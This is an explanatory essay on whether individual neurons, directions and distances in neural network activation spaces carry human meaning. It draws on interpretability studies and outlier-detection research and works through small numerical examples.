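# Do directions and distances inside neural networks mean anything to people?

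## Neurons, directions, distances and the argument against reading them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that converts an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Its developers choose the layout of the layers and a training procedure, but they do not write the rules of the conversion. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until the outputs are good enough, so nobody designs the intermediate numbers that each layer produces.

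Two groups of researchers try to use those numbers. Interpretability researchers want to know what the numbers stand for. Outlier-detection researchers want a warning when an input is unlike anything in the training data. In *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision*, the computer scientist Dietterich gives the example of a self-driving car trained in Europe that meets a kangaroo in Australia. Both groups treat the numbers as positions in a space, so it matters to both whether directions and distances in that space mean anything to people.

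### From an input to a point

A photograph enters the network as a list of pixel brightnesses, x. A neuron multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. In a widely used design it then replaces any negative total with zero:

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The result is the neuron's activation for that input. With inputs 3 and 1, weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, the activation is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. If the inputs swap places, the total is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2 and the activation is 0.

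A layer runs many neurons side by side, and the list of all their activations is the activation vector, z, which the next layer takes as its input. In a simple feedforward network, each layer passes its output only to the next, so a single layer's vector fully determines everything that happens afterwards (Bau, 2024, *Geometry of Distributed Representations*). Researchers therefore usually study one layer at a time. In transformers, the design behind current AI assistants, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers that all the layers share, and researchers often study that list instead (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

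The activations of two neurons give the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) uses the example of an image classifier with a layer of 384 neurons, whose activations give the coordinates of a point in a space of 384 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the arithmetic is the same. The space of activation vectors is called the feature space.

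A direction is a fixed set of weights v, one for each neuron. An input's score along that direction is the weighted sum of its activations z, v · z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … . A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Image classifiers compute such scores in their last layer, which has one set of weights for each class, and they label the input with the highest-scoring class.

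Suppose a layer has two neurons. A dog in the picture adds 2 to the first neuron's activation and 1 to the second's, or (2, 1) as a vector. A wheel adds (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both things, so an activation of 2 on the first neuron could come from one dog or two wheels. Along the direction (2, −1), a dog scores 2×2 − 1×1 = 3 and a wheel scores 2×1 − 1×2 = 0. A picture with a dog and a wheel gives (3, 3), which also scores 3, the same as the dog alone. This weighted sum of the two neurons therefore isolates dogs exactly, although neither neuron does so by itself. The direction (−1, 2) isolates wheels in the same way.

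### Measuring how far apart two points are

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line length:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … ]

The dog picture is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 from the wheel picture and √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 from a blank image, which is at (0, 0). So the dog is closer to the wheel than to the blank image, even though the direction (2, −1) separates dogs from wheels perfectly. The dog and wheel points are close together because both neurons respond to both objects.

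Cosine similarity ignores how far each point is from the origin and compares only the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Dog and wheel have a cosine similarity of 4/5 = 0.8. A dog that registers twice as strongly, at (4, 2), has a cosine similarity of 1 with the ordinary dog, although the Euclidean distance between them is 2.24. The formula is undefined for the blank image because it would divide by zero.

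Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a mean, after rescaling each direction by how much the data vary along it:

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the training points, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how much each pair of neurons varies together. Dietterich writes the formula without the square root, which changes the numbers but not their order. He also explains that the formula is needed because Euclidean distance in effect counts the same information twice when two measurements are correlated.

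Suppose the two-neuron layer receives blank pictures, dogs, wheels and pictures with both equally often. Their mean activation is (1.5, 1.5). The points spread widely along the diagonal on which both activations rise together (standard deviation 1.5) and narrowly across it (0.5). The blank picture's Euclidean distance from the mean is 2.12 and the dog's is only 0.71, so the blank looks three times as unusual. Mahalanobis distance divides each part of the gap by the spread in that direction, which puts all four kinds of picture at 1.41, consistent with their being equally common. Applying the same rescaling to distances between two points reverses the earlier ranking.

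| Pair of pictures | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Distance after Mahalanobis rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wheel | 1.41 | 0.80 | 2.83 |
| Dog and blank | 2.24 | undefined | 2.00 |
| Dog and a dog twice as strong | 2.24 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

After rescaling, the dog picture is closer to the blank picture than to the wheel picture. Someone counting objects would agree, since it takes one change to turn a dog picture into a blank one and two to turn it into a wheel picture. Rescaling changes only the distance formula, not the activations.

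Pictures drawn on paper can mislead about larger layers. The outer tenth of the radius accounts for 19% of a flat disc's area, but 99.997% of the volume of a ball in 100 dimensions. Dietterich warns that the distances between pairs of points in such spaces bunch tightly, so "near" and "far" differ less than intuition suggests.

An outlier is a point far from the training points under a stated distance. The simplest detector scores a new point by its distance to the nearest training point, and a steadier version averages the distances to several near neighbours. Researchers often test a detector on novel-class inputs, which are inputs of a kind absent from the training data. For instance, they might train a network on the handwritten digits 1 to 5 and then show it all ten digits.

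The usual measure of how well a detector separates novel inputs from familiar ones is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of novel inputs that the detector catches against the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold loosens. The area equals the chance that the detector scores a random novel input as stranger than a random familiar one. If two novel inputs score 5 and 3 and two familiar ones score 4 and 1, the novel input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not show why an input scored high.

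### When people choose the axes

Outliers are easiest to understand when people have chosen what to measure. The statistician Ronald Fisher's iris data, a standard teaching example, record the sepal and petal measurements of three species: setosa, versicolor and virginica. If the training data contain only versicolor and virginica, and each flower is plotted by sepal length and petal length, a setosa lands far from every training point because its petals are much shorter. If versicolor or virginica were the missing species instead, the two lengths together would still pick out most of its flowers.

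A botanist can describe this outlier ("the petals are far too short") and check it with a ruler. The distance is meaningful because each axis has a name and a unit, and someone chose it to help tell irises apart.

The approach also works on less tidy data. Dietterich reports a benchmark study in which Andrew Emmott and colleagues labelled some of the classes in each of 19 public data sets as anomalies, then generated 11,888 test problems by varying how rare, difficult and clustered the anomalies were. The two best methods were average distance to the nearest neighbours and isolation forest, which isolates points by random splits and also approximates a distance.

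Even with well-chosen axes, an outlier isn't always interesting. Dietterich uses the term "nuisance novelty" for differences that are irrelevant to the task, such as a change in a picture's background. A flower can be an outlier because someone measured it in the wrong unit.

### When training produces the axes

The 384 numbers in a trained layer have no names or units. Dietterich writes that hand-chosen measurements, by contrast, have two advantages: they are meaningful, and people can therefore design a suitable distance for them. He finds "no easy distance metrics" for images. He writes that researchers have little or no control over the layout of the space that a trained network produces, and he asks whether Euclidean distance is valid there.

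Dietterich's worry comes from how classifiers are trained. Training rewards a layer for keeping the known classes apart, but not for placing similar things close together in general or for leaving room for unfamiliar objects, such as an unknown species or a kangaroo. An unfamiliar object may well land among familiar ones. In his 2021 lectures, Dietterich says a detector needs a space where images with similar contents lie near each other.

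Outlier-detection and interpretability papers use the word "feature" differently. In outlier-detection papers, a feature is usually one coordinate of the data, such as the petal length of an iris or, for a network, a single number in z. In interpretability papers, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in the space of activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the network handles it. They add that the concepts inside a network need not have any natural human description. A layer with 384 neurons has exactly 384 features in the outlier-detection sense, but it may have many more in the interpretability sense if networks store more properties than they have neurons, an idea known as superposition. Calling a coordinate of z a "neuron" leaves "feature"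 free for the represented property.

### The argument in four steps

The case against reading feature space depends on what counts as recognisable. A reasonable test is that a neuron, direction or distance is human-meaningful if people who have seen examples can say what it responds to and then predict its response to new inputs.

1. Single neurons are rarely recognisable to people.
2. Directions that combine several neurons are no better.
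3. Distances are built from the same neurons and directions, so distances have no human meaning either.
4. An outlier is a point at a large distance from the training points, so "outlier" in feature space is not a notion that a person would recognise.

The claim about single neurons is empirical and has partial support. Bau writes that some neurons seem to encode specific concepts, while many others lack a clear link to anything people understand. Barez and colleagues report that neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated, and they call such neurons polysemantic. However, these findings apply to many neurons, and the argument requires something close to nearly all.

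The claim about directions does not follow from the claim about neurons, even though a direction is only a weighted sum of neurons. In the dog and wheel example, two entangled neurons together gave one clean reading of "dog". Whether real networks contain many such directions is again a matter of observation, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that at least some concepts correspond to directions.

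Unlike the two claims before it, step 3 is an inference, from unreadable neurons and directions to meaningless distances, and it needs testing separately even if both claims are true. Unreadable neurons alone cannot support it. If the axes of the iris plot are turned by 45 degrees, each new axis is a mixture of sepal and petal length that no botanist would name, but every Euclidean distance stays the same and the setosa stands out as clearly as before. A defender of the argument can reply that petal length is still a direction in the turned plot, while a trained network has no such nameable direction. But people can often see that two faces are alike without being able to name any respect in which they are alike, and distances in a network might match judgements of that sort even if no direction had a name.

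The conclusion about outliers also conflates matching human judgement with being explainable. A high AUROC against human labels would show that a detector's scores track what people find strange, even if nobody could say what the detector picked up in any particular image. The iris plot lets a reader see both how unusual a flower is and why. If distances in a trained network provide only the ranking, "outlier" still has some connection to human judgement, though a weaker one than it has for a botanist measuring flowers with a ruler.

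## The case that neither neurons nor directions mean anything to people

Researchers usually label a neuron by running a large collection of inputs through the network, picking out the few that activate the neuron most (its top-activating examples), and looking for something those inputs share. If the top ten photographs all show dogs, they call it a dog neuron. Sceptics object that the top-activating examples for an arbitrary direction look just as meaningful, which would make such examples poor evidence about any particular neuron or direction.

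### Random directions look as meaningful as neurons

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made this comparison in image classifiers. For each neuron, they took a set of images that had played no part in training and searched it for the images with the highest activations. They then drew a random direction, which means a random weight for every neuron in the layer, and searched the same images for the highest scores along it. Both searches look for the images x that maximise

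v · z(x)

where z(x) is the activation vector for image x, and v stands for the neuron or the random direction.

Szegedy and colleagues first studied a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection. The images that most strongly activated one neuron shared a round lower stroke, and those for another neuron shared a diagonal straight stroke. The top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left, and those for another random direction shared a round stroke at the top. They repeated the search with AlexNet, which classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and the top images again looked coherent for both neurons and random directions. They concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

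They themselves thought the meaning lies in the space as a whole, so any direction through it captures some of that meaning. They pointed to earlier work on word vectors, where directions capture relations and analogies between words even though the individual coordinates probably mean nothing. If they are right, neurons have no special status but directions are meaningful, and the second step of the sceptical argument fails.

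The sceptic concludes the opposite. A layer has infinitely many directions, and the network can't have learned a separate human concept for each. If people still find a theme in the top images for any direction they try, then they learn nothing about the direction by finding one.

The experiment can't settle which reading is right. Szegedy and colleagues judged rows of images by eye, without independent raters or rows of randomly chosen images for comparison. Later researchers disputed the finding itself by rotating the axes of image networks and counting how many recognisable detectors survived.

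### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) added the missing comparison in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, using the 768 numbers its final layer produces to represent a whole sentence. They ran 624,712 sentences through it from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

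In the Quora dataset, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, they began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone who had seen only the Quora sentences would have called this a song neuron and failed to predict what it responds to in the other datasets.

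Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how common this was by showing pairs of annotators sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set came from the top of a list or was drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron's list | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction's list | 33 | 82% | 18% |
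| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The bottom row shows that the top-activating sentences did have something in common, which rules out the crudest sceptical reading, that people see patterns in anything. But the pattern often changed from one collection to another, with each neuron showing an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

The samples are small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between neurons and random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the paper reports no confidence intervals. Standard 95% intervals calculated from the counts are about 61% to 91% for neurons and about 66% to 91% for random directions.

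### Why top-activating examples mislead

The main explanation is geometric. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences at the top of a list are those furthest out along the direction, and they are often neighbours.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and sentences about cooking cluster at (4, 0), sentences about football at (0, 4) and sentences about tax at (1, 1). Along an arbitrary direction, (0.8, 0.6), cooking sentences score 0.8×4 + 0.6×0 = 3.2, football sentences score 2.4 and tax sentences score 1.4. The top ten sentences are all about cooking, so an annotator would label the direction "cooking". In a collection with no cooking sentences, the top ten would all be about football, and the label would be "football". Each list covers a single subject because the sentences were already clustered by subject.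 Neither label describes the direction, which gives fairly high scores to both subjects.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this account in two ways. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its activation vector with high accuracy, which confirms that the collections lie in different regions. They also checked whether the top ten sentences were as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. The two sets of distances overlapped by an average of 0.026 for directions that annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for the others, a statistically clear difference. But both figures are low on a scale that runs to 1, so closeness may not account for every pattern.

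Annotators contributed errors of their own. One recorded patterns for 56% of the directions they saw, and another for 92%.

Outliers also had a large effect on the lists. The most distant 1% of the Quora sentences filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. A researcher who labels neurons from such lists often sees the same few unusual sentences. But the illusion persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10% of sentences, so outliers did not cause the whole problem.

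The same paper contains evidence against the strongest sceptical claim. Bolukbasi and colleagues split the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed a steady trend, against about 1.7% expected by chance. Across all four collections, the share fell to 1.9%, though chance would produce almost none. They concluded that BERT has some directions that keep their meaning everywhere, and that top-activating examples are a bad way to find them.

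Researchers have since moved towards tests that change a network's activations and observe the effect on its output. Random directions can pass some of these tests too. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a control experiment that tested 50 random directions in each of three layers of a language model. Between 40% and 72% of them, depending on the layer, passed the screening step, and some gave the text a "melancholic" or "soft" tone. Some learned directions had the more specific effect of bringing out the model's assistant persona, which none of the random ones did.

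Researchers also disagree about directions found by swapping activations between inputs. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that this method can produce illusions of its own. Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the definition of "illusion" was so broad that it covered even intuitive and desirable explanations. They blamed the illusions seen in practice on how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its method.

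### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron can also respond to several unrelated things within one collection. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) looked for such neurons in the layer before the output of ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each neuron, they took the 100 ImageNet images that activated it most, cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron, sorted the crops into two groups and measured how different the groups were.

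Some neurons responded to seemingly unrelated things. Neuron 1929 responded to lipstick and wild boar, and neuron 1506 to white spots on dark round objects and to birds' wings. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give another example from the same study, neuron 696, which responded to hedge mazes and small terriers. Other neurons were much easier to interpret. Neuron 1498 responded to lines, and neuron 712 to the texture of coral.

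These examples show that entangled neurons exist, but Dreyer and colleagues chose them to illustrate different degrees of entanglement, so they do not show how common each degree is. To decide whether two crops looked alike, Dreyer and colleagues measured the distance between the crops' activation vectors in CLIP, another neural network. They acknowledge that they assumed these distances track human judgement and that future work should check this with people. People can see without CLIP that lipstick and boars are unrelated, but any count of entangled neurons made this way relies on distances in a feature space. That should be awkward for a sceptic who doubts that such distances mean anything to people.

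Entangled neurons also appear in recent language models. *DUNE* (2026) describes three neurons in a small version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. One responds to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose, and another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. The third responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose. It had the highest automatic explanation score of the three, 0.93, so a high score does not guarantee that a neuron responds to only one kind of thing.

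### How many neurons can be explained at all

The best-known attempt to count readable neurons in a language model is by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), a team at OpenAI. They used the language model GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The team gave GPT-4 passages of text along with a neuron's activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week". It then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. They scored each explanation by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect explanation would score 1.

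OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and "the vast majority" scored poorly. Most of the neurons with high-scoring explanations were "not very interesting".

A neuron may score low because it is entangled, because it responds to one thing that people have no word for, or because GPT-4 explained it poorly. Human explanations were better than GPT-4's, and stronger explainer models produced higher average scores. The results therefore show how many neurons GPT-4 could explain briefly in 2023, which may be fewer than a person could explain with more effort.

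High scores were unreliable too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons they counted with scores of 0.8 or above. Only 64% of the test sentences that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the sentences that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. The "days of the week" neuron did not activate on a sentence about Thursday but did on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these neurons, explanations with higher GPT-4 scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

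The scoring method explains part of the gap. It used only ten passages per neuron, five with high activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is half wrong, but five random passages will rarely mention 2001, so the error will rarely lower the score.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected GPT-2's output in the way their labels implied. For example, GPT-2 can complete the phrase "The year after 2023 is", so they replaced the activation of a neuron labeled "years" with its value for a different year and checked whether the answer changed to match. In tests of this kind, they found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels. But the labels predicted activations much better than random ones did, so they contained some information.

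Recent reviews still accept the broad finding about neurons. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite the GPT-2 results and write that many neurons do not correspond directly to concepts people understand. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) calls the neuron "fundamentally challenged" as a unit of interpretation.

The methods have changed considerably since 2023. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes how researchers improved the explainer models and began to consider a neuron's effect on the output as well as what activates it. Many also switched from neurons to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. In *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), these directions scored about 0.6 for interpretability, roughly four times the score for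 neurons. But automatic scores need careful controls. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for trained networks and networks with randomised weights.

Other researchers kept working with neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the text that activates an entangled neuron into groups and writes a separate explanation for each. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a language model's computation takes about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder directions. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. This result makes it hard to argue that neurons are just an arbitrary set of axes, though a neuron that controls a behaviour may still be difficult to label.

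### From unreadable axes to unreadable distances

The sceptic then argues that if the axes are unreadable, distances are too. Squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per neuron. For Fisher's irises the sum has two terms, and a botanist can see that petal length contributes most of the total for a setosa. For a layer of 384 neurons it has 384. If an input differs from its nearest training point by 0.5 on every neuron, the distance is √(384 × 0.25) = 9.8, and each neuron contributes about a quarter of one per cent of the squared total. An input that differs by 9.8 on one neuron and matches on all the others is just as far away, so the distance alone does not show whether two inputs differ slightly on every neuron or greatly on one.

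Listing the neurons that contribute most to the difference between two inputs doesn't settle what the difference is, because a neuron's label can cover unrelated things. If neuron 1929 contributes most, the inputs might differ in something to do with lipstick or boars.

The choice of axes also affects how much each axis contributes to a distance. In the earlier example, a dog at (2, 1) and a wheel at (1, 2) differ by 1 on each neuron, so each neuron contributes half of the squared distance. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the distance stays the same, but one new axis contributes all of it and the other none. Any description of how two inputs differ therefore depends on which axes we choose. If random directions are as good as neurons, as Szegedy and colleagues concluded, there is no reason to prefer one description to another.

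Solinsky and Pakhomov give a mathematical reason to doubt that networks have preferred axes. They call it an "unwarranted assumption" that individual positions in an activation vector mean something. In the parts of a network that only multiply and add, changing the next layer's weights can cancel any reversible change of coordinates in one layer, so the output stays the same. They do accept that some directions are readable, since they use sparse autoencoders to find directions for grammatical number.

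In Solinsky and Pakhomov's example, a network that stores "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1) behaves identically to one that stores them as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1). But the distances differ. In the first network, each pair of concepts is 1.41 apart. In the second, "noun" is 5.6 from "animal" and 10.2 from "singular". A sceptic can fairly ask which set of distances a person should recognise. The argument is weaker for layers that replace negative totals with zero, because that operation acts on each neuron separately and so somewhat favours lining up concepts with neurons. Solinsky and Pakhomov accept this but note that many entangled neurons remain.

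Dreyer and colleagues found a case in which distances mixed relevant and irrelevant differences. One neuron they studied, number 1028, responds to vegetation on the horizon. When they compared images that activated it, the distances between whole activation vectors were sometimes too large, because aeroplanes or boats elsewhere in the images also affected the vectors. Such problems would also fit Dietterich and Guyer's conclusion in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022) that outlier detection "has not worked well in deep learning".

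This is a good argument that people cannot tell what a distance means from the distance alone, but it doesn't show that distances fail to match human judgement. Researchers can test that by comparing distances with people's ratings of similarity. The sceptic's own evidence suggests that some distances do match. The BERT illusion arises because sentences that lie close together tend to have similar meanings, so short distances mean something to people, at least in BERT.

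The sceptic can reply that knowing what closeness means does not explain why an outlier is far from everything else. The Quora sentences that topped the most neurons' lists were also, on average, the farthest from other sentences. They concerned a Snoop Dogg lyric, songs like one by Noel Gallagher, and the television programme *Skins*. All three contain doubled quotation marks, which may be what makes them outliers, but this explanation rests on a pattern found in a few extreme examples, as did the idea that neuron 221 was a song neuron. To test it, someone would have to remove the extra quotation marks and measure the distances again.

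## The case that many single neurons are readable after all

In 2017, a team at MIT turned the axes of a layer in an image network to random new positions and found that the number people could recognise fell steeply. It would have stayed the same if random directions were as readable as neurons. Since 2025, several groups have also argued that neurons in language models are worth re-examining, after many researchers had abandoned them in favour of sparse autoencoders.

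### Scoring neurons against labelled images

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) wanted a measure that did not depend on someone finding a theme in a few top images. They built Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

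The networks they studied were convolutional, which means that each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and so produces a map of activations rather than a single number. For each neuron, the team set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. The regions above the threshold, M, are where the neuron responds strongly. The team compared them with the regions L that carry the label for a concept:

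IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in at least one of M and L)

IoU stands for intersection over union. It is 0 if the regions never overlap and 1 if they match exactly. Suppose a neuron's strong responses cover 1,000 pixels, lamps also cover 1,000 pixels, and the two overlap on 400. Together they cover 1,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/1,600 = 0.25.

Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04. That cutoff is low: in the lamp example, an overlap of about 77 pixels would reach it. But high scores are often impossible because M covers so little of the images. If a concept fills 5% of the image area, even a neuron that responds to nothing else can score only about 0.1. Other cutoffs changed how many neurons counted as detectors, but not how the networks ranked.

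The team also had people judge neurons in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and coasts. Raters looked at the image patches that activated each neuron most and judged whether a short description written by an earlier rater fitted them. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 neurons (76%) had a description that raters accepted. Across all five convolutional layers, 882 of 1,376 neurons (64%) did. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that 114 of the 194 readable neurons in the last layer responded to objects, while colours and textures dominated the first layer.

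### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues give two possible explanations for readable neurons. The first is that most directions in feature space correspond to concepts, so neurons are no more readable than other directions. This was the default view after Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions were as coherent as neurons. The second is that readable directions are unusual, and training aligns them with individual neurons.

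Rotating the axes distinguishes the two explanations. Suppose a layer has one neuron for dogs and one for wheels, so that a dog gives (1, 0) and a wheel gives (0, 1). After a 45-degree rotation, the dog is at (0.71, 0.71) and the wheel at (−0.71, 0.71). The second axis now responds equally to both, and neither axis isolates either concept. If concepts were instead scattered in every direction, the rotation would make some readable axes unreadable and create about as many new readable ones.

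Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and counted how many different concepts had a detector. The count fell by 80%. When they rotated the axes gradually, the count fell as the rotation grew.

The rotation did not affect the network's abilities, because the network gives exactly the same output for every image if the next layer first undoes the rotation. As with the turned iris plot, the distances also stayed the same, even though the layer lost most of its recognisable axes.

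The fall contradicts the claim that any direction is as good as a neuron, at least for this layer and these concepts. The result is compatible with what Szegedy and colleagues saw, because a random direction can have ten coherent top images and still fail the overlap test, which counts every region above the threshold in the whole collection.

The rotation test doesn't show that most neurons are readable, because it counts distinct concepts rather than neurons. A minority of readable neurons could produce the whole drop in that count. The method also keeps only the best-matching concept for each neuron, so a neuron that responded to lipstick and wild boar could still count as a lipstick detector. But a neuron that responds to something people would recognise scores badly if Broden has no label for it.

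The ratings are better evidence about whether most neurons are readable, since people accepted descriptions for about three-quarters of the neurons in one layer. But the raters saw only the image patches that activated each neuron most, so they could have missed other things it responds to. Newer image networks may also differ from AlexNet. *DUNE* illustrates entanglement with a neuron from the last layer of DINOv2, a more recent vision model. The images that highly activate this neuron have no evident connection, but it is a single neuron chosen as an illustration, and nobody has repeated the AlexNet ratings on it and its neighbours.

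### Why training might favour the neurons' axes

Solinsky and Pakhomov accept that the step that replaces negative totals with zero somewhat favours the neurons' axes, because it acts on each neuron separately. The step's effect on a signal depends on which features share a neuron.

If the clean dog and wheel neurons from earlier each add a constant of −0.5, weak signals drop out. A picture of a wheel might produce a wheel signal of 2 and a mistaken dog signal of 0.3. The dog neuron's total is then 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which becomes 0, while the wheel neuron's is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the layer removes the mistaken dog signal and keeps the wheel signal.

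Now suppose the layer stores dog along (0.71, 0.71) and wheel along (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's total is negative and becomes 0. The second receives 0.71 × (0.3 + 2) − 0.5 = 1.13. The scores along the dog and wheel directions are then both 0.71 × 1.13 = 0.80, so the layer's output no longer distinguishes a wheel from a dog. A network that has to filter features one at a time therefore does better if each feature has its own neuron, but a network with many more features than neurons cannot do this for all of them.

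Language models provide some evidence that this matters. In a transformer, a feed-forward layer reads the shared running list of numbers, computes a longer list of activations, and converts those back to the original length:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, vᵢ is the fixed vector it adds to the output per unit of activation, and b is a constant. The elementwise step acts on the activations a, but nothing similar acts on the output.

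Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of activations, and the smallest set of outputs, that could account for a model's choice of verb form. The sets of activations were about 100 times smaller. They hypothesize that the elementwise step causes the difference. The finding also helps explain why neurons have a poor reputation, because earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used the outputs to represent "neurons".

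### A few neurons can control a behaviour

Arora and colleagues worked with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. They gave it the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and measured how strongly it preferred "have" to "has". They then ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on this preference, kept the top few, and fixed all the others at their average activations. The share of the preference that survives is called faithfulness:

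faithfulness = (P_kept − P_none) / (P_all − P_none)

P_all is the preference in the intact model, P_none is the preference with every neuron fixed at its average, and P_kept is the preference with only the chosen neurons active. If these are 5, 1 and 4.6, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. A good set should also be complete, meaning that fixing the chosen neurons at their averages and leaving the rest active should destroy the preference.

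With a common method of estimating influence, the sets of neurons had to be somewhat larger than the sets of sparse-autoencoder directions. A more accurate method removed this difference, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step, the state, and changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

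These results concern how few neurons matter and what happens when researchers change them, but a person shown examples that activate one of those 200 neurons might still not be able to tell what it responds to. The sentences also came from a few templates, which could make the task unusually easy to isolate.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead ran ten million passages of ordinary text through the same Llama model. They found groups of neurons that were repeatedly influential together and tested the groups on new passages. One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Removing the six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average, compared with only 0.08 when they kept the six and removed nearly all the rest of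 the 86,016 neurons in those layers.

Removing any single neuron in the group made almost no difference, because the others compensated. A test that switches off one neuron at a time can therefore miss what each neuron does.

Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new passages, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Shilov and colleagues warn that their search misses some groups, so the true share may be higher. Many of the groups have simple functions, such as completing common phrases. A language model labeled the groups, and its labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

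### Neurons against learned directions on standard tests

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, made a more direct comparison between neurons and learned directions. They ran feed-forward neurons from five language models through SAEBench, a set of tests other researchers had designed for sparse autoencoders. One test, sparse probing, checks whether a simple classifier can read a property such as sentiment from the activations. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, sparse autoencoders scored 0.846 and neurons 0.827. People who inspected both by hand found recognisable concepts about as easily in the neurons as in the learned directions.

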